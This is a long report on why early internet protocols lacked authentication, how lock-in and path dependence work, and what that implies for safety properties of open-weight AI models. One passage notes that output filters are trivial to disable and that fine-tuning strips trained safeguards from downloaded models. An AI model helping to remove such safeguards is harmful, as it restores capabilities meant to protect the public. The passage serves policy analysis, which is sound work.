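# Early technical defaults without safety properties, and what they imply for open AI models

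## What a default is, and what it means for a safety property to be missing

Computers built by different companies can exchange messages because their makers follow the same written rules. Some of the most widely used rules, including those for email and for routing internet traffic, came into general use with no way for a receiver to check who had sent a message. Engineers later designed the missing checks, but after decades they are still not used everywhere. Based on this history, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) warn in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that the longer security is left out of the new protocols connecting AI agents to software tools, the harder it will be to add. The same reasoning can be extended to AI models that anyone can download and build on, though it may not fit them as well. If it does fit, and a few of these models are becoming defaults, their protections have to be in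 place before that happens.

A default is what a system does, or what people use, when nobody chooses something else. If a phone locks after a minute because its owner never changed that setting, the one-minute lock is a default. A whole product can also be a default. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how people use downloadable language models, describes "multiple eras of model defaults", meaning the successive models that developers built on as a matter of course.

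A specification is a document that sets out what a conforming product does, and a standard is a shared specification that lets different makers' products work together. Some standards come from formal bodies, while others become standards because enough people use them. Bucknall and colleagues remark that this blurs the line in practice between a standard and a protocol (a set of rules for the format and exchange of data).

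A safety property is a feature that prevents or limits harm. Security properties are safety properties that guard against deliberate attack, and writers on computing often use "safety" to mean only these. For example, *Joint Guidance Security by Design and Default*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts abroad, restricts "safety" to protecting customers from malicious cyber activity. AI models need the wider sense because a model's refusal to help someone build a weapon is a safety property, even though nobody has attacked the user's computer.

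Once a design is in wide use, it has an installed base, meaning all the equipment, software and copies that a change must reach or work with. In this report, to retrofit a property is to add it to such a design. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses the word more broadly, in its entry for "add-on security", to cover protections added any time after a system becomes operational. The argument from history depends on the narrower sense because it is about how much harder wide use makes it to add a property.

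### Missing properties and bugs

A bug is a product's failure to follow its specification. If a specification requires receivers to reject any command longer than 100 characters and one maker's product accepts longer ones, that maker can fix the fault alone, and the repaired product will still work with everyone else's. A missing safety property is absent from the specification itself, so every product that follows the specification lacks it, however carefully it is built. Shirey makes a similar distinction between vulnerabilities of design or specification and those of implementation, and adds a third class, vulnerabilities of operation and management, which covers a sound product that somebody has set up badly.

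Calling a safety property "missing" also requires a standard for which properties the software should have. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, describes security as a series of somewhat independent properties, not all of which every application requires. Designers decide which ones they need using a threat model, which describes what an attacker can do and deliberately leaves some threats out of scope. People can therefore agree on every fact about a piece of software and still disagree about whether it has a flaw. Bucknall and colleagues report such a dispute from April 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used protocol between AI agents and tools. A security firm objected that the official toolkits pass a launch command to the operating system unchecked. Anthropic,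 the AI company that created MCP, answered that this was not a vulnerability, because the protocol's trust model assumes that the configuration containing the command is trustworthy.

### A message with a sender field that nobody checks

A small computer might control a reservoir's sluice gate and accept commands over a network. One message has three fields: sender "control room", recipient "gate 7" and command "open to 40 per cent". The computer reads them and opens the gate. The protocol doesn't require the computer to check the sender field, so any machine that can reach the network can write "control room" there and open the gate.

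Real protocols have had the same gap. The Internet Protocol, which carries packets of data between networks, does not authenticate the sender's address unless operators add a protective layer called IPsec. Rescorla and Korver write that an attacker can easily create a packet with any source address.

Authentication means checking that a message or command comes from its claimed sender. Shirey splits it into an identification step, in which a party presents a claimed identity, and a verification step, in which it presents evidence for the claim. The gate's protocol has only the identification step. Integrity means that data arrives as the sender sent it, so an intruder on the line who changes 40 to 90 violates it. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read the message. It matters little in this example, since anyone standing on the bank can see how far the gate is open. Integrity matters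 a great deal, but only together with authentication, because a forged command can also arrive unaltered.

### How a signature and a certificate would let the gate check

Signing a message means attaching cryptographic proof that it came from the stated sender and was not altered. The US federal standard for signing, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), describes a procedure that would work as follows at the reservoir.

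1. The control room generates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key.
2. To send a command, its software runs the message through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length. As CISA's *Understanding Digital Signatures* explains, changing any part of the message changes the digest completely.
3. The software computes a signature from the digest and the private key, and sends the message and the signature together.
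4. The gate's computer makes its own digest of the message it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits.

The test fails if somebody has changed 40 to 90, or if a forger without the private key wrote the whole message. The gate needs no secret of its own to run the test, so one control room can serve any number of gates.

The gate's computer still has to verify that the public key belongs to the control room. NIST gives the example of a person who makes a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. The signature would pass the mathematical check even though the claim is false. A certificate solves this problem by stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular owner. It is signed by a certification authority, a third party that the receiver already trusts. CISA compares a certificate to a driver's licence.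 The gate's computer would hold the authority's public key from the start, use it to check the certificate, and take the control room's key from the certificate.

Signatures don't keep a message confidential, according to IEEE's *Digital signatures*. They also don't stop a replay attack, in which an intruder records a genuine command on Monday and sends it again on Thursday, without needing to forge or even understand it. To prevent this, the signed part of the command must include something like a time or a running number, and the gate must check it. A better specification is also only part of the expense, because somebody has to issue the certificates, guard the private keys and replace stolen ones for as long as the gates are in service.

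### Absent, optional, or switched off

"The gate does not check signatures" could describe three different situations.

The property may be absent from the specification. The message format then has no place for a signature, and if a control room attached one, existing gates could not interpret the message. To add one, the standard's maintainers have to revise the format, makers have to build to the new version, and owners have to install the result.

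A safety property may be optional. Standards use fixed words to show how strongly something is required. In NIST's document, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a strong recommendation, and internet standards use MUST, SHOULD and MAY in a similar way. If gates MAY check signatures, a gate that ignores them conforms fully. Even a gate that checks them may still have to accept unsigned commands from older control rooms, and a forger can then leave the signature off. MCP's March 2025 specification, for example, introduced authorisation, which controls who may use a restricted server, as a feature that developers could leave out.

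A product may also be able to check signatures but ship with the check turned off. The owner can then turn it on in the settings, or the maker can turn it on by default in the next release, without changing the specification. CISA and its partner agencies describe products as "secure by default" when they are secure out of the box, with little or no configuration and no extra charge for security features. Charges matter because a protection that costs extra is effectively switched off for many owners.

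Gates obey forged commands in all of these situations, but the design lacks the safety property only in the first. In the others, the design includes the property but it protects hardly anyone, which is a problem for any argument that treats including a property early as the solution.

### Weights, families and derivatives

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively small program that uses them to produce text. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, and the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* defines them as parameters optimised during training and fine-tuning. Whatever the model has learned to do or refuse is stored in these numbers, not in a list of rules that an engineer could read and correct.

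An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Lambert and Brand prefer the term to "open-source" because it applies regardless of the licence or how much the developer has published about the model. The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. Because of this difference, a developer can patch or withdraw a closed model after a mistake, but has no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies of an open one, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

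A model family is the set of models that a developer releases under one name, such as Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba or Llama from Meta. A family includes models of many sizes and several generations, and Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the Qwen3 series alone. A family that becomes the default is therefore more like a maker's changing catalogue than a single version of a protocol.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on discharge letters. The result is a derivative, a model made by changing the weights of an existing one. Lambert and Brand count derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, using a tag that records the parent model. They exclude models with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a personal computer. Their count also misses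 derivatives that companies keep private.

Some of a model's safety properties are in its weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse certain requests, and others are outside the model, such as a filter that screens its answers. Casper and colleagues describe such filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the weights, and cite a body of experiments in which fine-tuning also removed the trained safeguards. The reservoir's owner wants the signature check to work, whereas the person running an open model may be the one the safeguard was meant to restrain. The distinction between a bug and a missing property is also less sharp for models, since no specification settles in advance how a model should answer every possible request.

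### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument from past standards to open models looks like this:

1. When the older designs became defaults, they lacked a safety property that later proved necessary.
2. Wide adoption then made that property costly to add.
3. The dominant open model families are in the same position as those designs.
4. So the safety properties of these models must be in place before wide adoption.

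Premise 1 is a historical claim. It is supported if the original specification had no mechanism for the property, and weakened if the designers provided one that nobody turned on. If they left out a check because no practical technique existed, premise 1 still holds, but advising them to build the check in early would not have helped.

Premise 2 is harder to test, because slow uptake has several possible causes. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish practical obstacles, such as extra computation, interrupted service and the need to keep working with old equipment, from economic ones, as when each adopter gains almost nothing until others adopt too. Both kinds fit the premise. But people also ignore protections that are weak or that guard against something they do not much fear, and in those cases the size of the installed base does not explain the slow uptake. The best evidence for the premise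 would be an effective protection that operators want but are slow to adopt because other people still run older systems. A quick retrofit across a large installed base would be evidence against it.

Premise 3 is an analogy, and it depends on whether the same mechanism is at work in both cases. Computers must share a protocol to communicate, so each new user makes the protocol more valuable to the rest. People can write to each other without using the same language model, so if users stay with a model family, it must be for another reason, such as the derivatives and tools they have built around it. Evidence that developers stay with a family after a better one appears, because switching is too hard, would support the premise. Rapid changes in the leading family would weaken it, and the "eras" that Lambert and Brand describe already suggest such changes. Even so, copies of a family that is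 no longer popular remain in use, along with any flaws they have.

Premise 4 is really the conclusion, and it follows from the other three only if developers know how to build the property in before release and the property lasts afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, warns that nobody can recall released weights and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards through fine-tuning. The first point is a reason to act early, but the second casts doubt on what early action achieves. Much therefore depends on tamper resistance, the amount of effort it takes to undo a safety property by changing a model's weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. A safeguard installed before release achieves very little if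 users can remove it in an afternoon, but premise 4 is much stronger if removing it takes closer to the effort of training a new model.

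## Why the protections were left out

Hardly anyone disputes that the internet protocols lacked authentication when they became defaults (premise 1). Why they lacked it is harder to settle, and it matters because each explanation leads to different advice. If the designers never foresaw an attack, they needed better foresight. If they foresaw one but cared more about something else, they made a tradeoff, which may have been a good one. If the cryptography was secret or too slow, they had no real choice. If they expected the programs at each end of a connection to supply the protection, any fault lies partly with whoever wrote those programs. People have offered all four explanations, often in interviews decades later, so documents from the time deserve more weight than recollections.

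### What was missing

Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn designed TCP/IP in the 1970s for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which already ran an experimental network called the ARPANET. The Internet Protocol (IP) moves packets of data, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order and the sender can resend whatever gets lost.

*Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite* (Bellovin, 1989) described flaws that exist "regardless of the correctness of any implementations", which makes them missing properties rather than bugs. Many computers on the network accepted a packet's source address as proof of who had sent it. The protocols that gateways used to exchange routing information had little or no authentication.

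Robert Morris had discovered one attack a few years earlier. When a TCP connection opens, each side sends a starting number that the other must acknowledge. An intruder who forges a trusted machine's address never sees the server's number, because the reply goes to the real machine. But the popular Berkeley version of Unix raised its starting number by a fixed amount every second, and by half that amount for each new connection. The intruder could open a connection from their own address, read the current number, predict the next one and send a command in the trusted machine's name.

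Following the specification exactly would not have stopped this attack. It required the sequence number counter to increase about 250,000 times a second, and Bellovin calculated that an intruder would still have a reasonable chance of success after 7,500 seconds, a little over two hours. In a commentary fifteen years later, *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"*, Bellovin conceded that trusting addresses was Berkeley's practice and that no official standard had approved it. TCP's designers had never promised that sequence numbers were hard to guess. The specification had no check on the sender's identity, and popular software relied on the sender's address, which did not prove it.

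### Which attackers the designers foresaw

David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the protocols, denies that the designers ignored security. "We knew that there were untrustworthy people out there," he told the Washington Post in *Net of Insecurity* (Timberg, 2015), adding that they had expected to keep such people out. In the same article, Cerf recalled that they had not focused on deliberate sabotage because getting the network to work at all was hard enough.

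Robert Metcalfe, who later co-invented Ethernet, warned the network's engineers about weak security as early as December 1973. His note, *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (Metcalfe, 1973), was number 602 in the Requests for Comments (RFCs), the series in which the engineers published notes and, later, standards. It listed three weaknesses. Many people chose passwords that were easy to guess, such as their machine's name spelled backwards. The phone numbers of the dial-in computers circulated widely, and callers did not have to identify themselves. Some people still enjoyed the challenge of breaking into systems. In the preceding weeks, intruders had crashed at least two major machines, and two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained a privileged password on a third.

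Metcalfe's memo shows that the network could not simply exclude untrustworthy people, because schoolchildren had got in four years after the first connection. It is weaker evidence that anyone foresaw the flaws Bellovin described. The faults in the memo, guessable passwords and open phone lines, lay in how people ran the machines and controlled access to them. The memo does not discuss a machine on the network that gives a false address.

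Recollections can also understate what people knew. Paul Vixie, an engineer known for his work on the domain name system, said in Axios' *We built the internet to be insecure* that nobody had imagined unwanted email. Yet in 1978, as Timberg recounts, a marketer at the Digital Equipment Corporation sent an advertisement to hundreds of ARPANET users. The Pentagon official in charge called it a flagrant violation of the rules and promised action. Reprimanding offenders was a workable defence while one office had authority over the whole network.

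Few people seem to have considered an attacker with a legitimate place on the network. Cerf remembers thinking about security in military terms, as protection in a hostile environment, rather than about members of the public attacking one another. Bellovin, by contrast, assumed in 1989 that the attacker already controlled a connected machine, perhaps a personal computer with no protection of its own. He was partly inspired by an accident at Bell Labs, in which someone plugged a new workstation into the wrong network and it took the gateway's address. Bellovin realised that anybody could do the same on purpose.

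### Where security stood among the goals

The fullest statement of the designers' priorities came from Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*. (DARPA is ARPA under its later name.) The overriding aim was to connect networks that already existed. Below it Clark set out seven goals, in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail.
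2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It accommodates a variety of networks.
4. Different organisations can manage their own parts of it.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Attaching a host takes little effort.
7. Operators can account for the resources used.

Clark argued that ranking the design goals differently would have produced an entirely different network. Survival came first because the sponsor was military, and accounting came last because an army at war cares more about mustering resources than keeping records of them. Clark thought a commercial network would have reversed the two.

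Security is not on the list. In comments added in 2013, Clark called this "somewhat odd" and noted that even the passage about surviving failures doesn't hint that somebody might cause them deliberately. So the paper doesn't quite support the claim that the designers weighed security and ranked it low. It is also a retrospective, written some fifteen years after the work began, and Clark admits that he found the original reasoning difficult to reconstruct.

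The goals that did rank high made protection harder. So that the network could survive failures, the designers had gateways keep no record of the conversations passing through them. If one gateway failed, packets could take another path, and the hosts at each end, which tracked what had arrived, could carry on. But without such a record, a gateway can do little to check whether a host is behaving properly. In his comments, Clark acknowledges that the architecture depends on trust in the hosts and offers no way to deal with those that misbehave. The designers tolerated this at first because the early experiments involved only a few versions of the host software, which they could control.

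The wish to include every kind of network also discouraged built-in protections. A network could join if it carried packets of reasonable size, perhaps 100 bytes at minimum, with reasonable reliability. Any further requirement, such as mandatory cryptography inside the network, would have excluded some networks or forced engineers to build the missing function separately for each one. Clark put security at the top when he drew up goals for a new internet architecture around 2008.

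### Secret, slow and restricted cryptography

Leyden (2014) reports in *Vint Cerf wanted to make internet secure from the start* that engineers wanted an encryption layer in the original TCP/IP specifications. The mathematics was still new. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and a practical algorithm, RSA, followed in 1977. According to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, Cerf had access to more advanced tools through a secret project for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, but could not share them with colleagues.

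Historians have since described part of that secret work. *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (Fidler and DuPont, 2017) examines the private line interface, an encryption device for packet networks. BBN, the company that built the ARPANET's switching computers, developed it around 1973. Bradley Fidler told Xconomy, in *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, that the military's encryption system was operating by 1976. He considers the usual story about a trusting community of researchers incomplete rather than wrong, because many people were working on network security but their results did not reach the civilian internet in time to shape it.

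Secrecy is a good explanation for the missing protections in the first drafts of TCP/IP, but a weaker one for the September 1981 specifications, which came out four years after RSA. By then, limited computing power was perhaps the bigger obstacle. Clark recalls that in the mid-1970s the designers rejected variable-length addresses because gateways would have struggled to read them at line speeds of about 1.5 megabits a second. At that speed, a 100-byte packet arrives roughly every half a millisecond. Bellovin cites 2.3 milliseconds for one software encryption on a machine executing a million instructions a second. A gateway that slow could not have encrypted or checked every packet without special hardware. Bellovin's remedy for guessable sequence numbers, though, needed only one encryption per connection, at the host, and took very little computing time.

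US arms-export rules added further uncertainty. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that discussing cryptography at a symposium could violate them. Few people outside government had regularly used encryption before the 1970s, as Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* points out, so the rules had hardly mattered to civilian engineers until then. They mattered far more in the 1990s, when companies wanted to sell products with strong encryption abroad. New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* describes the resulting dispute over whether American firms could do so.

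Export controls therefore explain the slow repairs better than the original omission, and they cannot fully explain even the repairs. When the United States and the European Union loosened the controls, many computer scientists expected a great many tools for encrypting messages all the way from sender to receiver. Mobile phone companies at the time did not even encrypt the radio link between a handset and its tower, according to an essay published by CIRSD, a policy institute.

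### Leaving protection to the endpoints

Some engineers had a principled reason to keep encryption out of the network. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that if a function can work completely only with the help of the applications at each end of a connection, building it into the network is often wasted effort, because the applications still have to do the job.

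The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet for errors, but a faulty disk or a mistake in the copying program can still damage the file. The receiving program therefore has to compare the finished copy with the original anyway, so making the network perfectly reliable would only speed up the transfer.

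Saltzer and colleagues gave three reasons for leaving encryption to applications too. If the network encrypts, users must trust it with their keys. The data is also exposed between reaching the destination computer and reaching the right program, and that program must still check whether the message is authentic. Encrypting in the application solves all three problems. They did see a use for automatic encryption by the network, which could stop a careless or malicious user from sending out readable secrets, but they regarded this as a separate requirement.

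The end-to-end argument is sound as far as it goes, but it probably isn't why the protections were originally left out. The earliest written version is a draft by Saltzer (1980), which came after most of the design work on TCP/IP. Clark later commented that the early thinking came before the principle had a name, though he added that the idea was already "lurking" in the design.

Deciding where protection belongs also does not make anyone responsible for providing it. The Berkeley programs that trusted source addresses ran at the endpoints, where the end-to-end principle puts the check, but they relied on the network for a guarantee it had never provided. Saltzer and colleagues report a similar mistake at MIT, with no attacker involved. Programmers there knew that the network checked packets on every hop between gateways and assumed that their files were safe. One gateway was swapping a pair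 of bytes about once in every million bytes while the data was in its memory, where no check applied. This corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old printouts by hand.

The end-to-end principle does not justify leaving authentication out of routing. When gateways exchange information about routes, they are the endpoints, so an application on someone's computer cannot authenticate those messages for them.

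### Whether a secure design would have won

If Cerf and Kahn had managed to require encryption, the internet might have been safer. It is also possible that hardly anyone would have adopted their safe protocol and the world would have connected its computers some other way. The fate of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), TCP/IP's main rival in the 1980s, can look like evidence for the second outcome.

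The International Organization for Standardization and the international telegraph and telephone committee developed OSI with support from the European Community, national telephone administrations and manufacturers including IBM. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the committees aimed for complete formal specifications before working versions existed. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications very complex, and manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. The engineers behind TCP/IP, by contrast, tested their specifications in running software and revised them as they went. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their own work by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the World Wide Web after 1993 made TCP/IP practically impossible to displace.

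OSI's defeat does show that official backing and thorough specification may not be enough against software that people already use. A team that delays release to perfect its protections runs the same risk. But the case is little evidence about security in particular, because OSI was also late, complicated and hard to implement. Its security wasn't built in from the beginning either, since ISO published the basic model in 1984 and the security architecture in 1989. People were still willing to adopt an OSI security standard when they could use it without the rest of OSI. Internet security still depends on digital certificates in OSI's X.509 format.

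The encrypted military network is a closer comparison. Its users accepted the expense because, in Fidler's account, an insecure network would have been useless to them, and their organisations could issue keys and order people to use them. Universities trying to connect whatever computers they owned had neither the need nor the means. Mandatory encryption in the 1970s would probably have limited TCP/IP to fewer users. A modest check by each host when a connection opened would have been much less of a burden, and nothing in the history of OSI suggests that TCP/IP would have lost its lead because of it.

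### The Morris worm and the failure to revisit

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who had discovered the guessable starting numbers, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. It disabled more than 6,000 of them, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The worm relied on bugs in particular programs, not on the weakness Morris had discovered. Timberg reports that when the news reached a meeting Clark was chairing, an engineer from a computer company said, "I thought I had fixed that bug." Bellovin had nearly finished the 1989 paper by then and left such flaws out of it. The worm is therefore poor evidence of the harm caused by the missing properties.

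The worm changed people's idea of who might attack, because this attacker was a member of the community. The change was not immediate or complete. Cornell's inquiry, quoted by Bucknall and colleagues, maintained that scholars "should not have to build walls as high as the sky" to protect their privacy. But Clark remembers that by the early 1990s security was an important objective that nobody had yet achieved. The internet's standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force, later stopped approving protocols whose only required form of authentication was an unencrypted password. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the worm, since businesses and the general public were coming online at the same time.

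Many of the network's builders regard criticism of the early design as hindsight. David Crocker, who helped develop modern email, told Timberg that it is "silly" to suppose anyone could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years ago, since nobody knows how to solve them today. Alex McKenzie, who worked on the ARPANET at BBN, told Xconomy that its builders had thought of it as a prototype and expected a successor that would avoid its mistakes. The historian Janet Abbate says, "They thought they were building a classroom, and it turned into a bank." Leaving out authentication was a reasonable decision for a few dozen research sites with little worth stealing.

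The reasons for leaving out the protections were temporary, and the people in charge had opportunities to reconsider as the network grew. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET's managers permanently disabled its old protocol, so every host had to run TCP/IP. Evidently they could still impose a change on everyone at once. That same year the military judged the growing network a security risk and moved its own machines to a separate one. This protected the military's traffic but did not change the shared protocols.

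The engineers of 1983 had good reasons to leave out strong cryptography. It was still expensive, and no organisation existed to vouch for the keys of thousands of strangers. The guessable starting numbers are harder to excuse. Morris described the weakness in February 1985, and Bellovin published a remedy that required few resources in 1989. According to a column in Network World, manufacturers generally tried to close the hole only after a well-publicised attack in 1994, and even then did not add all the protection Bellovin recommended. The size of the installed base cannot explain this nine-year delay, because each host chooses its own starting numbers. A manufacturer could have made them unpredictable without waiting for anyone else or breaking connections to older machines.

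## When slow change counts as lock-in

The slow spread of a protection supports premise 2 only if wide use of the older design causes the delay. Economists have argued since the 1980s about how to tell such cases from ordinary delay. Most of their examples are typewriters, railways and video recorders, but the same tests work for protocols.

### Lock-in and what resembles it

Lock-in is a state in which a better alternative exists but users stay with the old design because anyone who switched alone would lose by it. The alternative counts as better only if users would gain more in total from all switching than they would spend on the move.

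Slow change is diffusion rather than lock-in when a person gains by switching alone. The change takes time only because people hear of it late or wait until their old equipment wears out. A phone with encrypted storage protects its owner whether or not the neighbours have one, so such phones spread as fast as people buy new phones. TCP's guessable initial sequence numbers were also fixed slowly, but this was not lock-in, because any manufacturer could have made the change alone.

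Keeping an old design can also be a sound decision. Suppose an old pump costs £40 a day to run, and a new one would cost £30 a day plus £15 a day to pay off the purchase. The owner should keep the old pump until it fails, even though the new one is better. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, a survey of the economic literature, calls durable equipment the most trivial reason why past choices persist, because its influence ends when the equipment is retired. Railway gauge is harder to explain. None of the original track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in service, yet over half of the world's railways use the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches that George Stephenson knew from a coal tramway near Newcastle. The gauge persists because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit the equipment still in use.

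Technical debt is the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut. Bucknall and colleagues adapt the term to describe the internet's decades-long "security debt". The comparison fits in that the work grows the longer it is left. But a company can fix its own code when it chooses and keep the benefit, whereas nobody owns the internet's shared protocols in that way.

### How early buyers can decide for everyone

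The best-known model of lock-in comes from economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Each buyer chooses whichever technology benefits them more at that moment and keeps it. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and each technology improves as more people use it.

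Puffert gives a version with numbers. At the start, a buyer who prefers technology A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to the next buyer's payoff from it. The market might then develop as follows.

1. The first buyer happens to prefer A and takes it, for a payoff of 10 rather than 8.
2. While the two technologies stay close, all buyers take their favourite. A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like the score in a coin-tossing game.
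3. By chance, more of the early buyers prefer A, and after 100 purchases A has 60 users and B has 40. A buyer who prefers B would now get 8 + 6 = 14 from A and 10 + 4 = 14 from B.
4. One more A-lover arrives and takes A. The next buyer who prefers B gets 14.1 from A and 14 from B, and takes A too. From now on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow.
5. After 200 purchases A has 160 users and B still has 40. A buyer who prefers B gets 24 from A and only 14 from B.

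A subsidy of 0.2 would have kept the buyer in step 4 with B. A hundred purchases later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10. The process locks in as soon as either technology leads by 21, and a fair coin-tossing game takes 441 tosses on average to reach that lead. The first few hundred buyers therefore usually determine which technology all later buyers adopt, and nobody can predict which one it will be.

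Neither technology is better overall in this version, but Arthur also considered one in which the worse technology wins. All buyers are alike. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A because its payoff is higher, and every later buyer does the same for the same reason. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, but B's would have been 31 if those buyers had chosen B instead.

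These results depend on restrictive assumptions, which *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) lists for an earlier version of the model. It assumes that buyers cannot wait, that later purchases do not affect what earlier buyers get, and that nobody owns either technology or can set its price. If popularity makes a technology more expensive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good dam sites, the two technologies share the market. They can also share it if the improvement from wider use eventually levels off.

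Arthur thought the most common real case fits none of these models. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, users and their other equipment have adapted to it. TCP/IP, which suited a few dozen research sites, fits this description much better than that of a race decided by luck.

### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter because its type bars jammed when a typist hit keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival machines that could not jam in this way were appearing. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters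 that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905.

David traced this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was developed by its teachers on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted typewriters that trained typists could use, and typists wanted training on the machines most offices had, so each QWERTY typist and each QWERTY machine made the next more likely. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing a machine's keyboard was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David thought QWERTY was the wrong standard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly much faster keyboard in the 1930s, and US Navy experiments in the 1940s suggested that retraining typists on it would pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

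In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis answered that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. They retold the argument for the magazine Reason in *Typing Errors* (1996), which describes how they found the Navy report, held by an organisation called Dvorak International. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard had gone from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 given more QWERTY training had gained 28 per cent. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test score to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the early scores by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later investigator reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

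That investigator, Earle Strong, ran a better-controlled test for the US government in the 1950s. Practicing four hours a day, ten typists needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speeds on the Dvorak keyboard. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of equal skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

The reply is convincing about Dvorak's keyboard but less so about how QWERTY won. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed David's claim about who taught touch typing. They argued that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the decisive years. Puffert also cites the ergonomist Donald Norman's estimate that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives, compared with 2 to 6 per cent in the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis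 accept.

Even with Norman's figure, QWERTY is a poor example of lock-in today. A computer user can change the layout in the settings without waiting for employers, typing schools or anyone else, and David already mentions an Apple computer with a built-in switch. Few people have changed, mostly because it would take weeks of practice for a modest gain in speed, which is an ordinary reason to keep a layout that works.

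### Whether a better outcome was available

Liebowitz and Margolis then attacked the theory behind the story. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the general term for outcomes that depend on earlier choices. They illustrate them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. If the formats were equally good, chance may have chosen VHS, but nobody lost by it.
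- Second-degree path dependence leads to regret over something that nobody could have known. Betamax might have turned out to be better in ways that early buyers had no means of foreseeing.
- Third-degree path dependence means that people passed up an improvement that was both known and feasible. Most buyers might have preferred Betamax, for example, but bought VHS because each was unaware that the others felt the same.

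They regard only the third degree as a market failure and doubt that anyone has found a real case. In their history of the video formats, VHS won because its larger cassette held more tape, so a buyer could record a whole film.

Slow change counts as lock-in if people had a feasible improvement, at the time or later, and failed to take it. TCP/IP's lack of strong authentication was second-degree path dependence at worst in the 1970s, when the cryptography was new, secret or slow. It came closer to third-degree as computers became faster and the attacks became public.

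The strictness of the test depends on what counts as feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of getting everyone to agree, so they conclude that staying put is efficient if organising a joint move would cost more than the move is worth. They also expect somebody to profit from organising the move. For example, the owner of technology B in Arthur's second model could sell below cost to early buyers and charge later ones more. This is a good answer when the better technology has an owner, but nobody could have recovered such losses from later users of a free and open protocol.

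British coal wagons are a harder case for them. Collieries owned many of the small wagons that ran on Britain's railways until the middle of the twentieth century. Scott's research, summarised by Puffert, found that replacing them with large modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a yearly return of about 24 per cent. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone, and the law obliged them to haul those wagons at fixed rates or compensate the owners. The wagons survived until the government nationalised the railways and collieries after the Second World War, then were quickly replaced.

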